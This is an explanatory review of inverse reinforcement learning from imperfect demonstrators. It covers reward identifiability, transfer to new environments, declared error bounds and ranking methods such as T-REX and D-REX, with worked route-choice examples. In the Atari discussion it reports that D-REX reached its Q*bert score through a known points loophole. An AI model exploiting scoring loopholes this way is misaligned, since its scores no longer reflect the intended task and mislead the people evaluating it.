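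The theorem is true if "return" includes the entropy bonus. The driver then scores 0, and no policy scores higher. The paper's abstract claims only that the demonstrator is "soft-optimal", which is this weaker claim.

The error is in the proof of a supporting lemma. The proof sets the slope of a single recorded action's likelihood to zero, which would require the model to give that action a probability of 1, and no softmax model with finite values can do that. The slope should be averaged over all the demonstrator's actions, and this average is zero when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrator's. The proof also concludes that all the actions the demonstrator ever takes have equal value. If the demonstrator takes every action, this can be true only if they take them all equally often.

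The limit on improvement therefore applies to return plus entropy, so a learner that maximizes return alone can exceed the demonstrator on the learned reward. *BiCQL-ML* trained its policies with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning method that also adds an entropy bonus. If that bonus has the same weight as the one in the demonstrator model, perfect training reproduces the demonstrator's behavior, including its noise.

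### Chess players and majority votes

Removing the noise can also improve a learner that imitates without inferring a reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study models trained on the behaviour of many people. They say a model transcends its sources when it scores higher than the best of them.

A model that exactly imitates its demonstrators provably can't outperform the best of them if every person contributes equally to the data on every question. The model reproduces the average of their behaviour, so its score is the average of their scores. Lowering the trained model's temperature makes it nearly always choose the most probable option, so its output works like a vote among the demonstrators.

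Together, the two drivers take B on 40 per cent of days, C on 35 per cent and A on 25 per cent. A learner that imitates this mix exactly earns 0.5725 a day, less than the better driver's 0.59. A learner that always takes the most common route, B, earns 0.65. This corrects the mistake of the driver who favours C because the other driver doesn't share it. If two drivers favoured C for every one who favoured B, the most common route would be C.

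Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on chess games from the website Lichess, using only players up to a maximum rating. The training data included the moves and results but not the rules, the board or the players' ratings. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. At a temperature of 1, they didn't surpass the players they were trained on.

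A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, so low temperature may have helped partly by avoiding illegal moves. But the moves also improved. In games by the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, the share of moves that the chess program Stockfish ranked best rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent when the temperature fell from 1 to nearly zero. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose sensible moves but make different blunders at critical moments.

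A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a noisy player rated 1,500, but that a player rated 1,500 doesn't resemble a noisy one rated 2,000. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, which fits this explanation, although they could measure it only in positions that occurred often. If the stronger players share their remaining mistakes, a vote can't remove them. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their results show errors cancelling out, not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

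In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each got some of them wrong. With 100 experts who each got only a fifth of the facts right, a language model trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert. Because the experts' errors were independent and scattered over many wrong answers, the right answer was usually the most common one, even though only about a fifth of the experts gave it.

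Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, and describe another way to improve on the demonstrators that doesn't depend on independent errors or a low temperature. If lawyers write mostly about law and cryptographers mostly about cryptography, an exact imitator learns each subject mainly from people who know it, and can outperform any of them across the two subjects combined. They prove that, with two experts, this requires each expert to contribute, on average, more of the data on the questions where that expert does better.

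## New environments and new actions

The learners so far have acted in the demonstrator's environment, with the same actions available. The main defence of inferring rewards is that a learner that knows the reward can optimize it again when the environment changes, whereas a copied policy contains only responses to the old circumstances. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who demonstrate driving on a closed test track for a learner that will drive on city streets. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when government policy does. A model fitted to their old decisions therefore can't predict the effect of a new policy, but a model of what they want might. The study of Danish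 car owners relied on the same reasoning.

### A new route opens

Suppose a competent driver has always taken B, the best of the three routes under the true weights of (0.5, 0.5). A new route, D, then opens, with a speed score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.6. Its true value is 0.75 a day, compared with 0.65 for B. A learner that has inferred the right weights takes D and gains 0.10 a day more than the driver who keeps taking B.

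This is consistent with the proof that no policy beats the demonstrator under a feasible reward, because the proof compares policies within one environment and D wasn't open when the driver settled on B. For the same reason, the gain doesn't show that the driver ever made a mistake. The learner does better than a habit the driver formed before D opened. A competent driver who heard about D would switch to it too, and the learner would then do no better than the driver.

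The recordings don't establish that D is better, either. Weights of (0, 1) explain the habit equally well, because B is the safest of the old routes, and a learner with those weights stays on B. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, B is the best old route whenever speed has at most five eighths of the weight. D beats B only when speed has more than a quarter. The learner's choice therefore depends on how it handles the uncertainty, and the three groups of methods that Lazzati and Metelli distinguish give different answers:

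| What the learner does | Route | True value per day |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizes any one reward that fits | B or D | 0.65 or 0.75 |
| Minimizes its largest possible loss compared with the best route | D three days in five, otherwise B | 0.71 |
| Minimizes its average loss, treating all fitting weights as equally likely | D | 0.75 |

A learner that must be sure of doing no worse than the old habit has to stay on B, because safety might be all that matters. A different new route, as fast as B but safer, would guarantee a gain, because every nonzero weighting that makes B the best of the three old routes puts a positive weight on safety. This is true even if the learner doesn't know the signs of the weights in advance.

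Suppose the learner wrongly assumes that the commuter who always takes C is optimal, and infers weights of (−3, 1). If a new route opens with a speed of 0.2 and a safety of 0.3, the learner scores it −0.3, compared with −1.0 for C, and switches. It calculates a gain of 0.7 a day, but the true value falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If D opens instead, the learner turns it down, although D is both faster and safer than C. This wrong reward only made the learner copy the commuter on the old roads, but on new ones it can make the learner do much worse than the commuter's old habit.

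An existing route can also be new to the demonstrator. Perhaps the commuter has never heard of B and has been choosing between A and C. With non-negative weights, C beats A if speed has at most three sevenths of the weight, and B is the best of the three routes under all such weights. A learner that models the commuter this way recommends B and gains 0.15 a day. But this model requires the signs of the weights and a list of the routes the commuter knew about, and the recordings contain neither.

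### Rewards that agree in only one environment

Potential-based shaping can change a reward without affecting behaviour, but this may stop being true when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues show that for a softmax demonstrator with temperature $\tau$, the rewards that fit are exactly

$$r(s,a) = \tau\log\pi_E(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where the learner can choose any value $V(s)$ for each state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. The transition probabilities $P$ appear in the formula, and a choice of $V$ that made no difference in the old environment can matter in a new one.

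Suppose the retired driver's true reward is 1 for each day she chooses to stay in town and 0 for any other choice. The last column adds the shaped reward from the earlier town-and-coast example.

| Where she is | Her choice | True reward | True reward plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Stay | 1 | 2 |
| Town | Go to the coast | 0 | 10 |
| Coast | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Coast | Go to town | 0 | −9 |

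While the trains run, shaping adds 10 to the return of every policy that starts in town, so the demonstrator behaves the same way under both rewards. Suppose the railway then closes, and anyone who sets out for the coast ends the day back in town. A learner using the reward in the last column sets out every morning, because it expects 10 for setting out and only 2 for staying. Its true return is zero, whereas staying in town, as the demonstrator did, would have returned 10.

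Economists' conventions for picking one reward don't remove this problem. The learner can compare policies in the demonstrator's own environment without choosing a convention. But Hao and colleagues point out that in a new environment, the target is undefined until the learner chooses one, and that a convention chosen for convenience may not match what the demonstrator wants. They assume a softmax demonstrator and solve the equations for the old and new environments together. This makes the result less sensitive to errors in the inferred reward, but it can't correct a wrong convention.

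### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

The learner could also watch the retired driver while the railway is closed. Both choices then leave her in town, so her preference depends only on the immediate rewards. If she is perfectly optimal and stays, the learner can conclude only that its reward contains at most a ninth of the shaping. If she follows the softmax rule with a known temperature of 1, she stays on 73 per cent of days, and the learner can conclude that staying is worth exactly 1 more than setting out, so its reward can't contain any of the shaping.

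Cao and colleagues prove the general version for softmax demonstrators. If the learner observes demonstrators with the same reward under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or in some cases two discount factors, at most one reward fits both, up to an added constant. Adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, so a learner with this reward can plan correctly in any environment with the same states and actions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends such results to any number of demonstrators and to approximately known transition probabilities, but still assumes that all the demonstrators maximize the same reward.

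The qualifier "at most" is needed because sometimes no reward fits. When only A, B and C exist, many weights are consistent with the commuter's habit of taking C. If the slow, unsafe route with scores of (0.2, 0.3) opens and the commuter still takes C, only the weights (0, 0) make C optimal in both situations. Those weights make the reward constant, so it gives the learner no guidance in any environment. Watching the commuter in the second environment therefore exposes a mistake that the first could not. The learner could still avoid this conclusion if its reward class allowed a preference for C itself.

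In practice, it matters how much the environments differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a good state and a bad one. In one environment, actions have no effect on the next state, and in another they have almost none. The demonstrators therefore act nearly at random in both, and a reward with the wrong sign fits their behavior almost perfectly, even though the formal condition for identifying the reward holds. In a third environment, where actions matter, a learner using that reward heads for the bad state. They prove that a learned reward can transfer to any environment if the observed environments differ enough, and that a reward learned from one environment transfers to slightly changed versions of it. These results assume that the demonstrators are optimal for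 return plus a bonus for randomness. If they are not, the guarantees include an extra error term.

A learner that can choose the environments can identify the reward quickly. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner design tasks with known bonuses and penalties. For example, if the value of a day in town is set to zero and a day at the coast is worth between −1 and 1, the learner can offer a bonus for being at the coast and see whether the retired driver stays there or leaves for good. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices narrow it from 2 to about 0.002. One demonstration can test every state at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states. But the method depends on the demonstrator acting optimally in every task, because a single wrong choice can permanently exclude the true value from the range.

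If the learner can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues have it propose a policy for each one. When the proposal falls short of optimal by more than $\varepsilon$, the human demonstrates the optimal policy. With $d$ unknown reward weights, this happens at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ times. The learner may never identify the reward, because the same task could recur forever, but in that case it can copy the human's demonstration. It is guaranteed to nearly match an optimal human on all the other tasks.

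*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) compared reward inference with imitation in environments new to both. Its learner picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In random mazes, it often picked ones with no route to any goal. The demonstrator then wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

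They also generated sets of ten training environments, each with 20 states and five actions. After 100 recordings, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the largest shortfall from the optimum, multiplied by 100. In the "uniform" sets, the training environments differed from one another by similar amounts, and in the "uneven" sets, some differed much more than others.

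| Method | Uniform sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference, learner chooses environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward inference, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inference, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitation designed to cope with varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Reward inference did best when it used several environments. With only one, it did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions. This weakens the usual defence of inferring rewards, because most applications have recordings from a single environment. Villin and colleagues attribute the result to parts of the reward that can't be inferred from one environment. They prove that one component of the shortfall in a new environment shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of recordings. More recordings can't reduce the other component,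 which comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but didn't affect behaviour in any observed environment.

The simulated demonstrator was optimal for return plus an entropy bonus, so no method could have beaten it on that measure, and zero in this table means doing as well as it would have done in the new environment. When the demonstrator is suboptimal, the guarantees include an additional error proportional to its shortfall.

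### What the recordings never show

Re-optimizing a reward also requires knowing where actions lead, and recordings of a demonstrator show only the consequences of the demonstrator's own actions. Lazzati and colleagues handle this by defining a subset and a superset of the feasible reward set. The subset contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal wherever the unseen actions lead, and the superset contains those that do so for at least one possibility. Recordings are enough to confirm the rewards in the subset and rule out those outside the superset, but not to determine whether the rewards in between are feasible.

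If the learner has only recordings of a deterministic, optimal demonstrator, every reward in the smaller set gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. For example, somebody might ride a crowded bus each morning to a well-paid job. The obvious explanation, that the pay makes up for an unpleasant ride, isn't certain to make the ride optimal, because the recordings never show whether a person who stays at home gets paid anyway. Only rewards that make riding the bus at least as pleasant as staying at home are certain to do so. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that inference from such data comes close to copying actions. A second set of recordings, from somebody who tries other actions, can fix this by showing where those actions lead, and that person doesn't have to be skilled.

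Lazzati and Metelli address the remaining ambiguity by planning with the average of the feasible rewards. For an optimal demonstrator, this average is the copying reward of 1 or 0 in the states the demonstrator visits. In any other state, every action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions, because the recordings give no evidence about which action is better. They derive similar averages for softmax demonstrators, and each average depends on having the right model of behaviour. Their prior treats all policies equally in the original environment, but they prove that it can favour some policies in a new one.

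One test of the average used a ten-by-ten grid where the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new grid, the controls were reversed, so the action for "right" moved the learner left. The learner mostly tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the same squares, which is different from pursuing the demonstrator's goal.

With the same average, the learner that observed the competent driver would still choose B after D opens. If D had been on the list of actions all along but closed, it would get a reward of 0, like every other route the driver never took. When the learner averaged over the weights on speed and safety instead, it chose D, because the short list of features let it apply what it had inferred from the old routes to a road nobody had driven.

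## Information about how good the demonstrations are

Recordings show what a demonstrator did, but someone who knows the task can often say how well the demonstrator did it. An instructor might say that the commuter loses at most 0.15 a day, or that one driver is better than another. Such statements replace the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal with a different constraint on the reward.

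### A limit on the demonstrator's error

In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues accept any reward under which the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most a declared amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\pi_E) = \{\, r : \text{gap}_r(\pi_E) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The gap is the most any policy can gain over the demonstrator, so under these rewards the learner can never calculate a gain larger than $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero restores the feasible reward set and the original limit. With a positive $\varepsilon$, the true reward stays in the set even when the demonstrator makes mistakes, as long as the declared bound on the gap is correct.

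Knowing an upper limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal does not guarantee the learner any improvement unless other information rules out every reward under which the demonstrator is already optimal. Those rewards, which include all constant rewards, satisfy any such limit.

An upper limit on one demonstrator's error cannot raise the guaranteed improvement over that demonstrator. For a compact convex reward class, the guaranteed improvement equals the smallest gap in the class, and an upper limit removes only the rewards with the largest gaps. Suppose the commuter's weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so that taking route C loses at least 0.1375 a day. A declared limit of 0.15 narrows the weight on speed to between 0.50 and 0.64, but the guaranteed improvement stays at 0.1375. The narrower range still helps the learner choose a route, because B is now either the best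 route or within about 0.014 of it. A declared limit of 0.10 would leave no rewards at all, so either the declaration or the reward class would have to be wrong.

### Several weak demonstrators

The learner can rule out more rewards when several demonstrators pursue the same reward and it has a limit on how much each one loses. It keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit, so each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If a new demonstrator is known to lose little and takes actions that nobody else took, the learner can infer that those actions can't be very bad.

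Kim and colleagues ask how close the surviving rewards come to those that make the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ optimal. They measure the mismatch by the largest gap that $\pi^*$ has under any surviving reward. Their first theorem uses weighted mixes of the demonstrators. If $d$ is the occupancy measure of such a mix and $\varepsilon$ is the same weighted average of the declared limits, then

$$\text{mismatch} \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} |d(s,a) - d^*(s,a)| + \varepsilon,$$

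where $d^*$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi^*$. (They measure gaps per step and require rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1.) This bound is small only if some mix behaves almost optimally.

The second theorem needs no demonstrator, or mix of demonstrators, that is nearly optimal. Take a misleading reward $\tilde r$, under which $\pi^*$ has a gap of more than $\delta$. Suppose there is another reward $r'$ under which $\pi^*$ is optimal, and a demonstrator $k$ whose gap under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of its declared limit $\varepsilon_k$. Suppose also that replacing $r'$ with $\tilde r$ increases the lead of $\pi^*$ over that demonstrator. Then

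$$\text{gap}_{\tilde r}(\pi_k) = \text{gap}_{\tilde r}(\pi^*) + (\tilde r - r')\cdot(d^* - d_k) + \text{gap}_{r'}(\pi_k) \;>\; \delta + 0 + (\varepsilon_k - \delta) = \varepsilon_k.$$

The learner rejects $\tilde r$ because demonstrator $k$ would be worse under it than declared. If the learner can reject every misleading reward this way, the mismatch is at most $\delta$. The demonstrators can all be poor, but the declared limits have to be nearly exact, and anyone who could state them that exactly would know a lot about the true reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance.

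A small mismatch doesn't guarantee a good policy, because constant rewards add nothing to the mismatch. Optimizing a surviving reward is guaranteed to produce $\pi^*$ only if the mismatch is zero and no other policy ties with $\pi^*$. To avoid uninformative rewards, Kim and colleagues again maximize the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy assumed to be worse.

The experiments tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move a traveller to another cell. In one series, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other series, each demonstrator knew a different single portal and ignored the rest. The table shows the gap of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

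| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy, which models the demonstrators as noisy, hardly improved in the second series. For any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators don't know how to use it, so a method that fits their combined behaviour learns from the majority. The method with declared limits can combine what each demonstrator knows.

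The second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The method with declared limits averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323. The method with declared limits also had a baseline answer in which every tool was "unknown", which hinted that the placeholder was bad.

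Both experiments measure how well the methods recover the reward. Neither trains a policy on the inferred reward and compares it with the demonstrators. A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero in the grid test, although the rule for selecting a reward should prevent that.

### Weaker demonstrators alongside an optimal one

A racing team may have recordings of a champion and of several less skilled drivers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, assuming that one demonstrator is optimal and that each of the others performs worse than the optimal one by at most a known amount, from any starting state.

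Every accepted reward is in the optimal demonstrator's feasible set, so no policy can beat that demonstrator under any of them. The learner can improve on the weaker demonstrators, but it would gain just as much by copying the optimal one. Constant rewards also remain feasible, because the added constraints only limit how much worse the other demonstrators can be than the optimal one.

The weaker demonstrators show how bad a mistake is. In one of the paper's examples, the optimal demonstrator takes one action and a weaker one takes another. The optimal demonstrator's choice shows only that the first action is at least as good as the second. If the weaker demonstrator loses at most 0.1, the second action is at most 0.1 worse.

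This information can help when the environment changes. Suppose again that a competent driver always takes B and that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. When route D opened, a learner that had to be sure of doing no worse than the driver's old habit stayed on B. Now add a second driver who always takes A and is known to lose at most 0.10 a day. Speed must then have between 0.5 and 0.625 of the weight, so D is better than B by at least 0.10 a day. The learner can now switch to D and be sure of beating the old habit, although nobody can beat that habit on the old roads. However, Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set of possible rewards can require much more data when the added demonstrators act at random.

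### Better and worse

A statement that one demonstrator is better than another works differently from a limit on error. Kim and colleagues write it as

$$J_r(\pi_i) - J_r(\pi_j) \ge m_{ij},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the known difference. If this is positive, no constant reward can satisfy the inequality. Differences also add up along a chain. If the first demonstrator beats the second by 0.1 and the second beats the third by 0.2, every surviving reward separates the best policy from the worst by at least 0.3.

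The learner is now guaranteed to beat the worse demonstrator, if only by copying the better one. Beating the better one takes more. Suppose the commuter once tried the slow, unsafe route with scores of (0.2, 0.3) and reports that C is better by at least 0.1 a day. The learner doesn't know the sign of either weight, but the report requires

$$0.3w_1 + 0.2w_2 \ge 0.1.$$

None of the weights that make C optimal satisfies this, because they all penalize speed and reward safety at most half as strongly as they penalize speed, if at all. A single comparison has therefore ruled out that the commuter is optimal. By the earlier test, there is a policy that beats C under every remaining reward in a bounded class. One such policy takes A on 4 days in 21 and B on the others. Its lead over C in both speed and safety is 0.52 times C's lead over the slow route, so it beats C by at least 0.052 a day.

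This works because the two features link the routes' rewards. If each route could have its own unrelated reward, the report would give no information about A or B. A reward of 1 for C and 0 for everything else would still fit, so no improvement would be guaranteed.

### Learning from rankings

People often can't say by how much one performance beats another, but they can put the two in order. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that needs only such a ranking. It trains a neural network to assign rewards to states so that better recordings have higher totals. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward in a recording or clip $\tau$, the model's probability that $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$ is

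$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_j)}{\exp R(\tau_i) + \exp R(\tau_j)}.$$

Training raises the probability of the given order. An ordinary reinforcement learning program then optimizes the learned reward.

A constant reward gives clips of equal length the same total, and a zero reward gives all clips the same total, so strict rankings of such clips exclude these degenerate rewards. The rankings can still allow rewards under which the best demonstration is optimal, so whether T-REX improves on that demonstration depends on how the network generalises to behaviour it hasn't seen.

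T-REX was tested on eight Atari video games, using 12 recordings per game from a partly trained program. The recordings were ranked by true score, but the network did not see the scores. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled that recording's score in four. With rankings from crowdworkers, who chose the better recording 63 to 88 per cent of the time, it beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test on recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, it beat the best human recording in three of five games.

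In tests where simulated robots had to run forward, T-REX beat the demonstrations every time with two of the robots. With the four-legged Ant, where the learned reward tracked the true reward less closely, it did worse than the demonstrator in one of two tests.

Correct rankings can also lead this kind of method to the wrong reward. Kim and colleagues give an example with three actions, of which the first is best. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two nearly always take the second, and one always takes the third. The learner receives correct rankings that place each of the first three demonstrators above the last. Two of those three favor the second action and only one favors the first, so the best-fitting reward puts all its weight on the second. The example leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middle ones, which would have corrected the error.

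### A condition for beating the demonstrator

The first T-REX results came without a theory of when to expect an improvement. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, supplied a sufficient condition. Suppose the inferred reward is linear, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, and differs from the true reward $r^*$ by at most $e$ in any state. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in any feature expectation between the truly optimal policy and the learner's. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

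$$\text{gap}_{r^*}(\pi_E) \;>\; \Delta + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side bounds how far the learner can fall short of the optimum. The first term accounts for differences in behaviour and the second for errors in the reward. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than this bound, the learner must be better than the demonstrator.

An optimal demonstrator has a gap of zero and the right-hand side can't be negative, so the condition can't hold, however accurate the learner's reward is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the commuter's gap is 1.5 in return. If the learner finds the optimal policy, the condition allows reward errors of up to 0.075.

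The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a learner that took route A would get a return 0.5 higher than the commuter's, but its safety score would differ from B's by 0.5 a day, which makes $\Delta$ equal to 5. A learner also cannot check the condition, because both sides depend on the true reward.

Rankings can reduce the reward error. The same paper calculates that each random comparison should eliminate about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would eliminate about 99 per cent. But this percentage counts rewards, and those that remain could still include some under which the demonstrator is optimal.

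### Rankings made from noise

Collecting rankings takes work, so Brown and colleagues also proposed D-REX, which generates them. The learner first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. It then runs this policy with increasing shares of its actions replaced by random ones, and assumes that runs with more random actions are worse. T-REX learns a reward from the resulting ranking.

The noise replaces human judgement with an assumption that the demonstrator is better than random. The paper's own formula shows what this requires. Suppose there are $k$ actions, one of them optimal in each state, and the copied policy takes the optimal one with probability $b$. If the learner replaces a share $\eta$ of the actions with random ones, the share of suboptimal actions is

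$$(1-b)(1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

This rises with noise only if $b$ is greater than $1/k$, so the demonstrator has to choose the best action more often than it would at random.

The commuter, who always takes C, does worse than random. Adding noise mixes in A and B, which raises the true value from 0.50 a day towards 0.57, but D-REX would still rank the noisier trips lower. The best-fitting weights on speed and safety are proportional to (−5, 1). C is the best route under those weights, so the learner would copy the mistake. D-REX does help with the driver who takes B on 50 per cent of days, A on 30 per cent and C on 20 per cent. That driver is slightly better than random, the inferred weights favour safety, and the learner always takes B.

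Even when the assumption is true, these rankings do not guarantee improvement if the reward class is broad enough to include a reward for copying the demonstrator. That reward is consistent with every ranking, because more noise means fewer copied actions. D-REX's network takes states as input, not actions, which makes the copying reward harder to express.

In the paper's experiments, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The table shows the Atari results for both methods. The two studies used different demonstrations, so the table has a separate column for each study's best demonstration.

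| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
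| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The last column is a check on whether D-REX learned more than how to stay alive. Games end at different times, so a constant positive reward favours long games and is not degenerate. That reward alone was enough to beat the best demonstration in three games. D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of the seven, including Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing.

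D-REX got its very high Q*bert score from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and T-REX got its score by finding a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, a trick that never appeared in the demonstrations. The reward T-REX learned for Q*bert also matched the true scores poorly, so its success is weak evidence that the network had inferred what the demonstrator wanted.

In both studies, the researchers reported the best of three training runs, which they could identify only because they knew the true score. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these recordings, the learner sometimes stayed at the start screen collecting small rewards. The demonstrations also left plenty of room for improvement, because they came from programs whose training the researchers had stopped early.

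### Later tests of the noise assumption

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) pointed out in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. With three runs, its training objective places the middle run's total reward halfway between the other two, whether the noise levels are 0, 1 and 100 per cent or 0, 50 and 100 per cent. When they added noise to trained policies in ten environments, performance usually followed an S-shaped curve that differed from task to task.

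Their method, SSRR, estimates this curve and fits the reward to it. It also replaces the copied policy with one from an adversarial method trained with noise. On three simulated robots, the correlation between SSRR's inferred rewards and the true rewards was 0.94 to 0.97. D-REX's correlations were 0.85 for HalfCheetah, 0.62 for Ant and −0.02 for Hopper. SSRR did no better than D-REX on Hopper when it used D-REX's copied policy, so the order-only objective can't fully explain D-REX's low correlation there.

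| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

D-REX still beat the demonstrations on all three robots, but for these tests the researchers compared five learned rewards per method with the true reward and used the best one.

Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to play a topspin shot in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. Its successful shots were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrated ones and had more spin. This comparison leaves out the 25 per cent of shots that failed.

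Noise also can't produce every kind of bad behaviour. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) points out that a robot meant to run forward scores even lower by moving backwards than by moving with noise, and tests other ways of making performance worse. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023), which also builds on D-REX, still described SSRR as the state of the art for continuous control.

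### Estimating skill from the recordings

If nobody can rate the demonstrators, a learner can try to estimate their skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) assumes that demonstrator $i$ follows a softmax policy for the reward $r + b_i$, where $r$ is the true reward and $b_i$ is that demonstrator's bias. Each demonstrator also has a precision, which measures how consistently they choose the actions they think best. The learner estimates $r$, the biases and the precisions together from recordings that identify the demonstrator.

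They prove that treating all the demonstrators as one yields a policy only as good as their average, if all contribute equally. Their model allows a better policy but doesn't guarantee one, because the recordings fit both the true reward and a shared reward of zero with each demonstrator's whole reward counted as bias. They therefore penalize large biases, which assumes that people mostly want the same thing and that their errors differ.

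One of the two drivers favours B on half of days, and the other favours C on half of days. If both have the same precision and the learner penalizes the squares of their biases, the shared reward is the average of the rewards fitted to each driver separately. This average is −1.41 for A, −0.95 for B and −1.15 for C, so the learner takes B and outperforms both drivers. If both drivers had favoured C, the learner would have attributed their common mistake to the true reward.

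In simulated tests with inconsistent and biased demonstrators, the method scored 1.55 times the best demonstrator's return on Cartpole, a balancing task, and 1.28 times on Lunar Lander. A standard method scored 0.97 and 0.68 times. The tests favored the method because the simulated demonstrators made the kinds of error built into its model, with biases drawn at random. When Beliaev and Pedarsani removed the inconsistency and the bias, the method scored 1.00 on Cartpole, and a version trained only on recordings scored 0.98 on Lunar Lander.
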